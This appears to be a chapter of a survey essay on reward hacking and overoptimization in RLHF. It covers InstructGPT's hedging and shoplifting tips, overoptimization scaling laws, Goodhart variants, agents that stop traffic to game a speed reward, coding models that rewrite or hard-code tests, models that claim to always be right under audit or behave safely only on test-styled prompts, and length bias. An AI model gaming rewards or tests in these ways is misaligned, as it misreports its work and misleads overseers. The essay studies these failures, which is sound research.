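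Much of the helpfulness was also in GPT-3 already. Under the reward-model formula, the labelers' 85% preference for InstructGPT over GPT-3 corresponds to a gap of 1.7, and their 71% preference for InstructGPT over GPT-3 with a good prompt corresponds to a gap of 0.9. The prompt, which came from two researchers each spending an hour looking for the best one, thus closed about half the gap without any training. The spread to French may have a similar explanation. GPT-3 could already write French, and if it represented a request similarly in both languages, then training that changed its response in one would also change its response in the other. That would be encouraging about how language models represent meaning, but bad behavior learned in English could spread to French just as easily.

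Some undesirable behavior also spread. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that the result couldn't be predicted accurately and listed several possibilities. Ouyang and colleagues suspect this happened because they told labelers to reward answers that admitted uncertainty, so the reward model picked up that preference and the policy learned to hedge even when the answer was obvious. If they are right, hedging was a simple exploit that generalized as readily as helpfulness did.

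When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, the model said that some experts believe eating socks helps the brain come out of its altered state. The researchers attribute this to the small number of training prompts with false premises, though raters may also reward going along with a user's mistake. The model did worse when an instruction combined several constraints, such as a list of films from the 1930s set in France. It also gave tips on stealing from a grocery store, including wrapping food in foil and switching bar codes. This followed the rule it had learned, since the training labels put helpfulness above harmlessness. The final evaluations reversed that order because, the researchers say, they really cared about harmlessness and truthfulness.

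People's preference for the trained model does not even show that the reward model had learned what makes an answer helpful. *Reuse Your Rewards* (2024) applied reward models to languages other than the one they were trained on. Some of the dialogue reward models predicted human choices less accurately than the rule "pick the longer answer", yet training with them could still produce policies that won most comparisons against the starting model. Apparently, a crude reward model can improve a policy a good deal while easy improvements remain.

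### What InstructGPT could have exploited

The largest policy had little opportunity to find flaws in its reward model, even though it had 29 times as many parameters. In each training episode it received one prompt, wrote one answer and got one score. It had no files to edit, no tests to rewrite and no later turn in which to follow up on a plan, so an exploit like altering the record of test results was impossible, however capable the model. Good conduct in such a chat setting is therefore weak evidence about how agents that do have files and tests will behave, and some of those agents have since cheated.

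Exploits made of text remained possible, and the KL penalty would not have stopped all of them. Ouyang and colleagues set β at 0.02. In the earlier example, the made-up book title earned 0.5 more than the true answer. If the policy initially gave that title once in a thousand answers, giving it every time would add a penalty of 0.02 × ln(1,000), or 0.14. Even if it started at one in a million, the penalty would be only 0.28, still less than the gain. The penalty mainly prevented exploits that raised the reward very little, but that still made a difference, since human ratings were poor when the researchers removed it. Training without the penalty can also damage a model's writing for reasons other than reward exploits, but the poor ratings suggest that the reward model had flaws the policy could exploit.

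The hedging belongs at the top left of the table that crosses simplicity with sampling. It takes only a few stock phrases, GPT-3's training data contained plenty of them, and the scorer apparently gave them high scores. Both explanations predict that it would spread. The French story doesn't belong in the table, because nothing suggests that an exploit would have scored higher than writing the story.

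The convoluted exploits that InstructGPT never showed belong at the bottom right. Training ran for about 256,000 episodes. The weak model's ten-step exploit from the earlier example would have had a 97% chance of never appearing in that many episodes, so its absence from InstructGPT hardly favours either explanation.

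## Smooth overoptimization curves and what they can show

Measuring how overoptimization develops as a policy moves away from its starting point requires ratings at many points along the way, and human ratings are expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore used a second reward model in place of human raters. Their curves are the main evidence that overoptimization sets in gradually.

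### A reward model in place of people

Gao and colleagues used the scores of InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the gold reward. They created 100,000 synthetic comparisons by sampling pairs of answers from a policy and marking the answer with the higher gold score as preferred. They held back a tenth for validation and trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. Then they optimized against each proxy and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

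They optimized in two ways. One was reinforcement learning, in most runs without a KL penalty. The other was best-of-n sampling, which leaves the policy's weights alone: the policy writes n answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. For best-of-n, the KL divergence depends only on n:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

Here log is the natural logarithm. Picking the best of 1,000 answers comes to about 6 nats, and picking the best of 60,000 comes to about 10.

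### The two formulas

Gao and colleagues measured distance from the starting policy by d, the square root of the KL divergence, and set the starting policy's average reward to zero. The gold reward R then followed these formulas closely:

- Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The coefficient α describes how fast the gold reward rises at first, and β describes how strongly further optimization reduces the gain. Both depend on the proxy. The formula for reinforcement learning probably fails very close to the start, where it implies an infinite slope.

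With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gold reward under best-of-n peaks at d = α/(2β) = 2.5 and returns to zero at d = α/β = 5.

| n | KL divergence (nats) | d | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 6.25 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 1.16 |
| 200 billion | 25 | 5.00 | 0 |

The decline is slower still in reinforcement learning. The gold reward returns to zero at e times the distance at which it peaks. This is about 7.4 times the KL divergence at the peak, compared with 4 times for best-of-n.

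Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula when they had data only up to n = 1,000, and it predicted the results well when they later ran the experiment up to n = 60,000. The coefficient β fell smoothly as the proxy grew, so larger reward models withstood more optimization. The amount of training data also mattered, and proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance.

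### Why optimists find the curves reassuring

If overoptimization looks like this, developers can manage it. In the example, any n between about 120 and 31,000 gives at least 95% of the highest possible gold reward, so a developer who has people check answers occasionally can miss the best stopping point by a lot and still lose little gold reward. In these experiments, a KL penalty had about the same effect as stopping early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings. They also calculate that retraining the reward model on fresh comparisons in k rounds would add βd log k to the gold reward in reinforcement learning. This assumes that α and β stay the same in every round, and they did not test it.

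Optimists can also point to Gao and colleagues' finding that policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their highest gold reward at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold reward. If exploits are rare because policies lack the skill to find them, a more capable policy should exploit the same reward model sooner, and Gao and colleagues had expected something similar. One explanation they offer is that RLHF works like Bayesian inference from the starting policy, so a larger policy only models the human demonstrations more accurately.

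The earlier comparison covered only two policy sizes, and a recent experiment got a different result. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained policies of four sizes to write stories. A language model judged which of two stories was better, and a 32-billion-parameter model supplied the gold reward. When the judge reasoned before giving its verdict, the 8-billion-parameter policy reached its highest gold reward around step 130 and the 4-billion-parameter policy around step 320. The two smaller policies were still near their best when the run ended around step 460. Raychev and colleagues suggest that larger policies may exploit a judge's weaknesses sooner, but they did not establish the cause.

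They measured training steps rather than KL divergence, but that alone does not explain the disagreement, because Gao's larger policy moved less per step than the smaller one. The judge seems to matter more. When the judge gave verdicts without reasoning, the larger policies simply reached higher gold ratings. So policy size may make no difference with one reward model and a large difference with another, which is less reassuring than the original finding.

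### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

Goodhart's law is the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes four ways this can happen, following a classification by Manheim and Garrabrant. Gao and colleagues use the same four to interpret their curves.

**Regressional Goodhart** comes from noise. A basketball team that picks players by height alone gets tall players, but not the best ones. If the proxy is the gold reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, the gold reward rises by a fixed fraction of each increase in the proxy:

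variance of gold / (variance of gold + variance of noise)

If the noise has a quarter of the gold reward's variance, the fraction is 0.8. The policy improves less than its score does, but it never gets worse.

**Extremal Goodhart** occurs when optimization pushes outputs outside the range where the proxy was accurate. For example, longer answers may have been better throughout the reward model's training data, so the model gives long answers high scores even when extra text no longer helps.

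**Causal Goodhart** occurs when a feature correlates with quality but doesn't cause it. For example, informative answers tend to be long, but lengthening an answer doesn't make it informative.

**Adversarial Goodhart** occurs when the policy actively manipulates the proxy.

Simple noise cannot explain why the gold reward eventually fell. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline, and therefore β, mainly to extremal Goodhart. So their policies did learn to exploit the reward model, and past the peak they did so at the expense of the honest solution. The curves are evidence that exploitation was gradual, but they also count against the claim that helpfulness is simple enough for training to favor it over exploits.

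The smoothness of the measured decline is also puzzling, because *Embedded Agency* says that extremal Goodhart involves a sharp change in behaviour and is harder to anticipate than regressional Goodhart.

### What the averages hide

Overoptimization curves look smooth partly because each one averages over many prompts. Suppose the gold reward on each prompt dropped abruptly from 1 to −1, but at different points spread evenly between 5 and 15 nats. The average would fall in a straight line over that range, hiding the abrupt drop on each prompt.

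Gao and colleagues give the best-of-n answers to one riddle, "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of 10 answers was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was about a tornado and had a gold score of −0.34, despite a much higher proxy score than the sponge answer. The best of 3,000 was about a bore hole and had a gold score of 0.27, and the best of 30,000 was about a pothole and had a gold score of 0.55. On this question the gold score went up, down and up again, while the proxy score rose throughout.

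Smooth curves also provide little evidence about exploits that the policy rarely samples. Suppose every prompt has an exploit that the proxy scores above all other answers and that the policy writes once in a million answers. Best-of-n would select it 0.1% of the time at n = 1,000, too rarely to show in the average, but 6% of the time at n = 60,000 and 95% at n = 3 million. The gold reward would collapse between about d = 3.2 and d = 3.7, just beyond the range of the experiment, and a formula fitted to the earlier data would not predict this. Reinforcement learning can reach rarer exploits than best-of-n because it makes rewarded answers more common and then samples again.

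Another limit is that the gold model is itself a model of human preferences and makes its own mistakes. It correctly scored the pothole higher than the sponge in the riddle, but Gao and colleagues acknowledge that it may share some mistakes with the proxies. If both gave higher scores to answers with made-up book titles, a policy that invented more of them would appear to improve on both. The experiment also leaves out human raters' mistakes, since it measures only how far the proxy departs from the gold model.

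Raychev and colleagues found a clear case in which a high gold rating may not indicate good stories. When one of their policies was at its highest rating, 94% of its stories began with the same line. A different model compared stories from policies trained with the two kinds of judge, and it picked those that the gold model had rated higher in only 42 of 80 cases.

Gao and colleagues do not expect their results to cover adversarial Goodhart, because their models were "not powerful enough to implement adversarial strategies". They advise caution in extrapolating the curves, and think adversarial behaviour might arrive with abrupt phase transitions that break the trend. Like InstructGPT's good record, the study is weak evidence about convoluted exploits, because its policies probably could not have found them.

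### Errors with heavy tails

How large the reward model's errors can get also affects how gradual the decline is. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the proxy reward as the true utility plus an error. The error is heavy-tailed if the probability of an error above a given size shrinks more slowly than any exponential as that size grows, as with gains and losses on financial markets.

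Kwa and colleagues prove that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the starting policy, some policies earn an arbitrarily high average proxy reward at an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the starting policy. If the true utility is light-tailed, such a policy cannot be much more useful than the starting one, and its high score comes from rare, enormous errors in the proxy reward. They call this catastrophic Goodhart.

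An example shows why the KL penalty fails. Suppose a policy can raise its average reward by at least 10 in either of two ways. It can produce an answer with an error above 1,000 one time in 100, or an answer with an error above a million one time in 100,000. Suppose also that the starting policy's error exceeds x with probability 1/x³ under a heavy tail and e^−x under a light tail.

| Size of the error | How often the new policy produces it | KL cost, heavy tail | KL cost, light tail |
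|---|---|---|---|
| Above 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 0.15 nats | 9.9 nats |
| Above 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.0003 nats | 10 nats |

With a light tail, the policy's KL divergence is about 10 nats either way. With a heavy tail, the divergence is smaller for larger errors, because the policy needs them so rarely. Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the error is light-tailed and independent of the true utility, and the utility has no upper limit, then relaxing the KL penalty raises the utility of the best policy without bound.

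The theorem about heavy tails does not show that training would find the bad policies. In the example, the starting policy produces an error above 1,000 once in a billion answers, so a run of 76,800 answers has less than a 0.01% chance of containing one. The difficulty of reaching this exploit would offer a great deal of protection while it lasted, even though the KL penalty would offer almost none.

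Kwa and colleagues tested whether two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, produce heavy-tailed scores. They scored 30,000 random strings of tokens with each model, and 16,000 texts written by a language model with the larger one. The scores looked light-tailed, except that the larger model's scores on random strings were ambiguous. They then searched for strings with unusually high scores, using a method designed for attacking language models. The best string scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for ordinary text. It was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would require 13 nats of KL divergence, a large amount for an increase of about 0.02 in average reward. But Kwa and colleagues could try only a tiny fraction of the possible strings, so a better search might find a more serious exploit.

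If the tails are light, it is odd that Gao and colleagues saw any decline. Kwa and colleagues think they saw one because errors are not independent of utility. Whatever makes the proxy overrate an answer may also make the answer bad. They also mention that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than the open ones.

However, dependence between the goal and the error is not enough by itself to make optimization lower the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, prove that if the two are jointly normal and the goal varies more than the error, optimization keeps raising the goal however they are correlated. They also construct a heavy-tailed example in which large errors go with low values of the goal and optimization drives the goal to its minimum. An earlier analysis, *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024), found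 that when errors are independent of the goal, normal errors do little damage, but power-law errors with a thicker tail than the goal make proxy and goal negatively correlated among the highest scores.

*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes replacing the KL divergence with the Rényi divergence, which gives a larger penalty for making a very rare answer much more common. With the order-2 version, the penalties for the two heavy-tailed policies in the table would be 11.5 and 18.4 nats, so the larger error would get the larger penalty, unlike under KL. In the paper's experiments, which included rewards deliberately made heavy-tailed, the Rényi penalty kept proxy and gold reward closer together than a KL penalty did. Developers would need it only if real rewards turn out to have such tails, and so far the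 evidence is mostly against that.

### How far the data allow a policy to go

Gao and colleagues found no clean law for the effect of the amount of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proposed one in September 2026. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K nats, the achievable gain in gold reward grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

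Other researchers have reportedly found the same rise and fall of the gold reward in methods that train directly on comparisons, without a reward model.

The derivation treats training as a choice from a large pool of answers whose gold rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution. A policy with a budget of K nats can do about as well as picking the best of e^K draws, and the best of N draws lies roughly √(2 log N) standard deviations above the mean. But M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, and the data give no information about the rest. The lower of these two limits therefore determines the gain. A developer should let K grow in step with log M, since a smaller budget wastes data and a larger one risks overoptimization.

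The amount of optimization the data can support grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, M, so doubling M adds only about 0.7 nats. If data are the limit, doubling the achievable gain requires raising M to the fourth power, for example from a thousand comparisons to a trillion.

To test the law, Aouad and his colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They varied M from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest gold reward achievable with each proxy on 128 new prompts. When the gold model's labels had no noise, √(log M) explained 97% to 99% of the variation. With realistic noise, which flipped about a third of the labels, it explained about 95% or 96%. Each fit used ten trained proxies. For the smallest proxy, plain log M fitted about equally well, so the square root is less certain than the slow growth itself.

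These fits test only the part of the law that concerns data. Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted answers that a fixed model had already written, and took the best result over a range of KL budgets. They did not train a policy, and no people judged the answers.

The law is still useful for judging the optimists' argument, because its derivation yields smooth, predictable returns without a neural network or any preference for simple functions. It models only a choice among random numbers with limited information. A smooth curve is therefore not in itself evidence of simplicity bias. The derivation also assumes that each answer's reward is independent of every other's, which rules out a trick that works on many prompts at once. A policy that learned such a trick could depart from the curve quite suddenly.

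## Abrupt changes: capability thresholds and sudden takeovers in training

Gao and colleagues found that exploitation increased smoothly with optimization pressure, which they measured by KL divergence. Exploitation can also increase smoothly over the steps of a training run, or with capability, so that each slightly better model exploits the reward slightly more. One kind of smoothness doesn't guarantee the others. Optimists' expectation that future assistants will behave much like present ones depends on smoothness in capability, because future models will differ from present ones mainly in how capable they are.

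### Larger networks that stop the traffic

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested how capability affects reward exploitation in four simulated environments: road traffic, an epidemic, blood glucose control and the Atari game Riverraid. They trained agents on nine flawed rewards, then scored them with a true reward not used in training. They measured capability mainly by the size of the agent's networks, which they varied by a factor of between 100 and 10,000.

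In one traffic setting, cars join a highway from a ramp. The agent controls some of the cars and simulated human drivers control the rest. The true reward favours short commutes and gentle acceleration, but the flawed proxy reward replaces commute time with average speed. Smaller networks learn to merge, which slows the highway traffic slightly. Above a certain size, the networks stop their cars on the ramp instead. The highway cars greatly outnumber those on the ramp and no longer have to slow down, so the average speed rises. The average commute gets much longer because the people on the ramp are stuck. Pan and colleagues call such a change a phase transition, meaning that at some network size the agent's behaviour changes qualitatively, the proxy reward rises rapidly and the true reward drops.

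| Environment | Flawed rewards | True reward fell as networks grew | Fell in a phase transition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Epidemic | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Riverraid | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Blood glucose | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 9 | 5 | 4 |

The transition in the epidemic setting occurred with a reward that ignored political consequences. Larger networks imposed restrictions before the public could see signs of infection, which was good for health and the economy but likely to be unpopular. In the glucose setting, larger networks gave more insulin, which reduced the patient's health risk but raised the cost of treatment, and their behaviour did not change suddenly.

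Pan and colleagues also varied capability in three other ways. When they let the traffic agent choose its acceleration more precisely, the proxy reward stayed about the same but the true reward fell. When they gave the epidemic agent better information by testing more of the population, the true reward fell slightly. In Riverraid, longer training eventually lowered the true reward, although larger networks had not lowered it with the same type of flawed reward. A reward that is safe with larger networks may not be safe with longer training.

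These agents learned from scratch, without human writing or a reward model, so they are only indirect evidence about assistants. Still, anyone who had tested only the smaller traffic networks would have concluded that average speed was a good enough reward. It is unclear why the smaller networks merged. Keeping a car still is a very simple policy that even a tiny network can represent, so neither a preference for simplicity nor an inability to produce the exploit explains the threshold well. Perhaps the smaller networks were worse at learning which behaviour produced more reward.

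The speed reward was also an unusually bad proxy, the only one negatively correlated with the true reward. In other settings, exploitation occurred even though the proxy and true rewards were positively correlated.

### Larger language models

The evidence from language models is mixed. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained models to solve programming problems using an incomplete set of tests with three known loopholes. They counted an answer as a hack if it passed these tests but failed nearly all of a complete set. After the same training, the hack rate was 8% for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, 48% for one with 7 billion and 65% for one with 14 billion.

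Beigi and colleagues call this pattern "threshold-like", but three model sizes are too few to establish a threshold. The hack rate rose by about 18 percentage points per doubling from 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, and by 17 points from 7 to 14 billion. The results fit a steady increase just as well, and either pattern is consistent with the sceptics' explanation.

Other comparisons suggest that more capable models hack less. *SpecBench* (2026) compared coding agents' scores on visible and hidden tests, and found a smaller gap for models that did better on a general knowledge exam. Nearly all the models passed the visible tests, but the weaker ones did much worse on the hidden tests. Some of this gap probably reflects incompetence, since an agent can fail a hidden test without trying to cheat. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also found less hacking in larger models,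 although the rate was still 11.9% for a 32-billion-parameter model trained with the better of two rewards.

Factors other than size also affect how often a model hacks. *Countdown-Code* (2026) gave several models the same training in an exploitable environment, then measured hacking on a separate coding test. The rate reached 41% for a 7-billion-parameter model specialized in code, but 17% for a newer general model with 8 billion parameters.

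More capable models are better at finding exploits, but also better at earning the reward honestly. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) let two models, with 3 and 4 billion parameters, rewrite the tests that graded their programs. On medium and hard problems, both models ended up hacking. On easier problems, the 4-billion-parameter model kept solving them honestly, while the 3-billion-parameter model, which solved fewer, still ended up hacking. Wu and Tang then limited how many correct answers could contribute to each update. The lower the limit, the sooner hacking took over in both models.

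This result is mildly encouraging for the optimists, because the stronger model kept writing correct programs when it could, even though a successful hack earned the same reward. But training may have favored correct programs only because the model already produced them more often than working hacks.

### How an exploit takes over a training run

Wu and Tang's models began hacking abruptly. For about the first ten steps, the models tried to replace the tests in many of their answers, but the replacements contained checks that their own programs failed. They then mostly tried to solve the problems until about step 25, when they began replacing the tests with statements that just printed a message. This exploit soon dominated training. The pattern appeared with all five random seeds for both models. The exploit that worked was simpler than the one that had failed, so its complexity doesn't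 explain the delay.

The largest set of such runs comes from *SimHack*, published in October 2026, which trained Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B in 325 runs. In 305, the policy could write its own test function, as described earlier. In the other 20, the prompt showed example tests and the weaker check ran only those, so the policy could hard-code the expected answers. The researchers defined onset as the first step at which at least half of the sampled answers were hacks.

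The rate of hacking before training did not determine the onset, and some policies that hacked more at the start reached it much later than policies that hacked less. Onset also depended on the learning rate, the order of the problems and the number of answers sampled per problem. Sampling more answers could make onset earlier, as the unreachability explanation predicts. Training on easy problems first led to an earlier onset than many other orders. The researchers suggest that this left the hard problems until late in the run, when few correct answers competed with the hacks.

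In the hard-coding runs, the answers that passed only the examples were more often ordinary wrong programs than clear cases of hard-coding, yet hard-coding eventually dominated. This may be because hard-coding works on almost any problem, while a wrong program passes the examples only by luck.

The onset was still fairly predictable. The researchers fitted a simulator to ten runs of the smaller model and used it to predict the onset for the larger model under eight training recipes. On average, the predicted median was off by 11.3%, and the rank correlation between predicted and actual onsets was 0.85, where 1 is a perfect ordering. Predictions based on five real runs of each recipe were worse, with an error of 23.5% and a rank correlation of 0.67. One of the eight recipes had zero error under both methods, possibly because none of its runs reached onset and the researchers recorded the final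 step as the onset for such runs. Without that recipe, the errors would be 12.9% and 26.9%.

The researchers also used the simulator to pick four new orderings of the same problems. In real training, these delayed the onset by 96.6% on average compared with four standard orderings.

Models can use some exploits from the start of training, without first discovering them by chance. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes experiments by a team led by Pin-Yu Chen. In one, models graded their own answers under occasional audits and learned to claim that they were always right. In another, models learned to behave safely only when a request was written in the style of a safety test. The models found both exploits by chance and used them more and more after being rewarded. In a third experiment, the reward for a summary depended on how many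 words and phrases it shared with a reference text. Gaming this measure raised the reward from the beginning and became the dominant strategy without a period of discovery. The team tracked how many steps each new exploit took to dominate, but IBM's account gives no figures, so it doesn't show which takeovers were fastest.

### Sudden changes and the choice of measure

A common reply is that changes look sudden because of how researchers measure them. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, made this argument about skills that seem to appear abruptly in larger models. If a model gets each of L tokens right independently with probability p, it gets the whole answer right with probability p^L, so steady improvement in p can look like a jump in the number of correct answers. More than 92% of the abrupt gains that others had reported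 on a large collection of tests appeared under two measures that give no partial credit. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit for arithmetic, GPT-3's improvement with size looked smooth.

The same reasoning applies to the ten-step exploit discussed earlier. If a model's success rate at each step rises from 50% to 90%, its success rate for the whole exploit rises from about 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 3. Someone tracking the individual steps might anticipate this jump. But the model gets the reward only for completing the whole exploit, so training depends on the overall success rate rather than the rates for individual steps.

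A takeover during training can look sudden for a similar reason. The simulator in *SimHack* represents each problem's chance of a hack by its log-odds and changes these in small steps. The table shows how far through a takeover a policy would be at different hacking rates, if the takeover starts at a rate of 0.1% and ends at 95%. In the middle column, the log-odds rise by the same amount at every step. In the right-hand column, the size of each step is proportional to the current hacking rate, which roughly models the fact that training can reinforce only the exploits the policy samples.

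| Rate of hacking | Progress with a constant rise | Progress with a proportional rise |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 23% | 89% |
| 50% | 70% | 99.6% |
| 95% | 100% | 100% |

In the proportional case, a takeover lasting 1,000 steps would stay below 1% for about 894 steps and later rise from 50% to 95% in about four. Real runs are messier, but training can produce a curve like this without any sudden change in the training itself.

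The choice of measure explains some reported jumps but not all of them, as the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes. The traffic result does not depend on an all-or-nothing score, because commute time is continuous, although a steep slope could still look like a jump if few network sizes fell near the threshold. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested language models on two multiple-choice exams at many points in pretraining. The probability the models gave to the correct answer also began to improve only once their error at predicting text had fallen below a certain level.

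Another survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), describes an experiment that partly reconciles the two sides. Zhao and colleagues trained 200 to 250 small networks at each of several sizes, changing only the random seed. Near the size at which a skill appeared, some runs learned it and others failed, with few in between. The probability of learning it rose smoothly with size. If reward exploits follow the same pattern, they could seem to appear suddenly even though the risk grew smoothly. A company trains only a few of its largest models, so it would see several that don't exploit the reward, followed by one that does.

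### Warning signs and forecasts

Developers who only want to stop a bad run in time can tolerate a sudden takeover if they get a warning first. Beigi and colleagues looked for such a warning in their 14-billion-parameter model. They regularly showed it the same programs and asked whether each one was correct, whether it would pass an incomplete set of tests, and how to pass the tests without solving the problem. The model's answers to the last question crossed the researchers' threshold at about step 103. Sustained hacking, which they defined as a rate of at least 25% at two checks in a row, began at about step 164.

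A combined score from these questions added information beyond the current hack rate. When fewer than 5% of answers were hacks but the score was high, the hack rate 20 steps later averaged 37%. Reading the model's written reasoning was less reliable because it left out about a third of the understanding of exploits that direct questions revealed.

The share of programs that passed the complete tests peaked at 49% near step 100 and then fell to 12%, so the model stopped producing honest solutions that it had been able to produce earlier. When the researchers switched to the complete tests at step 180, hacking fell from 40% to 6% within 20 steps, but the model could still explain the exploits. After 80 steps on the complete tests, the researchers brought back the flawed ones, and sustained hacking returned in 22 steps instead of 164.

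Warnings of this kind help with a run already under way. Pan and colleagues tried to detect bad policies without access to the true reward by comparing them with a trusted policy from a smaller network. In the setting with the stopped cars, the best of three detectors gave a bad policy a higher suspicion score than a good one 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Each detector scored below 60% in at least one setting.

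Predicting how a more capable model will behave is harder, and the optimists' argument about future assistants depends on it. There is fairly good evidence that exploitation increases gradually with optimization pressure, at least when averaged over many prompts, but exploits often take over quickly within a training run. Four of Pan and colleagues' nine rewards produced a capability threshold, and the language model studies have found conflicting results on whether larger models hack more or less.

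The forecasts in *SimHack* probably support optimism more strongly than the smooth curves do, because they carried over from a small model to one nearly seven times its size. But the simulator learned from runs in which the smaller model could already use the same loophole. If the exploit had been too hard for the smaller model to find, those runs would have contained no examples of it, and the simulator would have had no basis for predicting when it would appear in the larger model.

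## Length bias: the first exploit that reward models taught

Most of the exploits in the previous section passed a program's tests without solving the problem. Years earlier, RLHF had taught models a simpler exploit, which was to write longer answers. Length bias is a reward model's tendency to score longer answers higher even when the extra text adds nothing. Researchers had noticed since 2020 that answers grew longer during RLHF, but mostly dismissed this as a side effect of the training algorithm. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) traced most of the increase to the reward models.

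### From a slight preference to a strong one

Singhal and colleagues studied three sets of comparisons. In WebGPT, people compared answers to general questions. In Stack, upvotes determined which of two answers to a technical question won. In RLCD, a language model wrote both a good reply and a deliberately worse one. The longer answer won 55.7% of the time in WebGPT, 59.6% in Stack and 63.1% in RLCD. This is reasonable, since longer answers often contain more information.

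Training can turn even the smallest of these preferences into a strong incentive. Suppose a reward model distinguishes two answers only by which is longer. To match a 55.7% preference for the longer one, it has to score that answer 0.23 higher. Singhal and colleagues set the KL penalty coefficient β to 0.04. At that setting, ideal training multiplies the odds of the longer answer over the shorter one by e^(0.23/0.04), or about 300.

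Real reward models can detect more than length, but these relied on it heavily. Among eight answers to the same prompt, the average correlation between length and score was 0.72 for WebGPT, 0.55 for Stack and 0.67 for RLCD. The researchers also tracked how confidently each reward model ranked its training pairs. Confidence stayed near zero for most pairs. In most of the pairs that a model ranked confidently and correctly, the longer answer was the preferred one. When a model was confidently wrong, it had usually picked the longer answer. The models may therefore have learned to reward length from a small number of easy pairs and learned little from the rest, much as the image classifiers learned the digits and ignored the vehicles.

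A made-up example shows how the policy responds. Let x be the length of an answer in hundreds of words, and let its quality be 3x − x², so added detail improves the answer up to 150 words and worsens it after that. The reward model measures quality correctly but adds x to the score.

| Length in words | Quality | Length term | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| 150 | 2.25 | 1.50 | 3.75 |
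| 200 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 4.00 |
| 250 | 1.25 | 2.50 | 3.75 |

A policy that starts at 100 words earns the most reward by going to 200, where quality has returned to its starting level, so the whole gain in reward comes from length. A penalty of 1 per hundred words would fix the problem. With a penalty of 2, the policy would earn the most reward at 100 words, where quality is 2.00, the same as with no penalty.

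### Length as the whole reward

Singhal and colleagues trained models with 7 billion parameters on each dataset to find out how much of the reward gain came from length. They grouped the answers by length, in bands 20 tokens wide (a token is a word or part of one), and compared rewards before and after training within each band. They also tried replacing the reward model with a formula that rewarded only closeness to a target length. Finally, they sampled eight answers from the starting model and kept the longest, as a comparison.

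| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens before RLHF | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average tokens after RLHF | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Wins against the starting model: learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Wins: length as the only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Wins: longest of eight answers | 48% | 57% | 52% |

The 2% for WebGPT is a rough estimate, because few answers from before and after training had similar lengths. With a stronger KL penalty, which kept the lengths closer together, the share was 15%. Stack's share was higher, probably in part because its answers were already near the maximum length.

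The length-only reward did about as well as the learned one on all three datasets. Language models judged these comparisons, and they may favour long answers. That preference can't fully explain the result, because on WebGPT the policy trained on length wrote shorter answers than the longest-of-eight method (118 tokens against 141) and still won more often. The researchers suggest that the KL penalty discouraged repetitive padding, so the policy had to write more descriptive answers to reach the target. When they removed the penalty, the win rate fell to 53% on WebGPT and 51% on RLCD.

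Attempts to correct the length bias had mixed results. Changes to the reinforcement learning step, such as penalizing length, usually shortened the answers, but they were still longer than before training, and the reward was lower. Some of these runs failed to learn at all.

Changing the data worked better on one dataset, Stack. The researchers removed comparisons until longer answers won no more often than shorter ones. On WebGPT, the reward model's accuracy then fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing, which suggests that it had learned little besides length (although balancing also left it less data). On RLCD, the balanced reward model still had a correlation of 0.62 with length. On Stack, however, balancing brought the policy closer to the intended solution. Its answers averaged 148 tokens, fewer than before training, and beat those from standard RLHF 57% of the time.

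### The same exploit without a reward model

Some newer methods skip the reward model. The best known is direct preference optimization (DPO), which adjusts the policy to make preferred answers more probable relative to rejected ones. Its implicit reward for an answer is β times the logarithm of the ratio of the answer's probability after training to its probability before.

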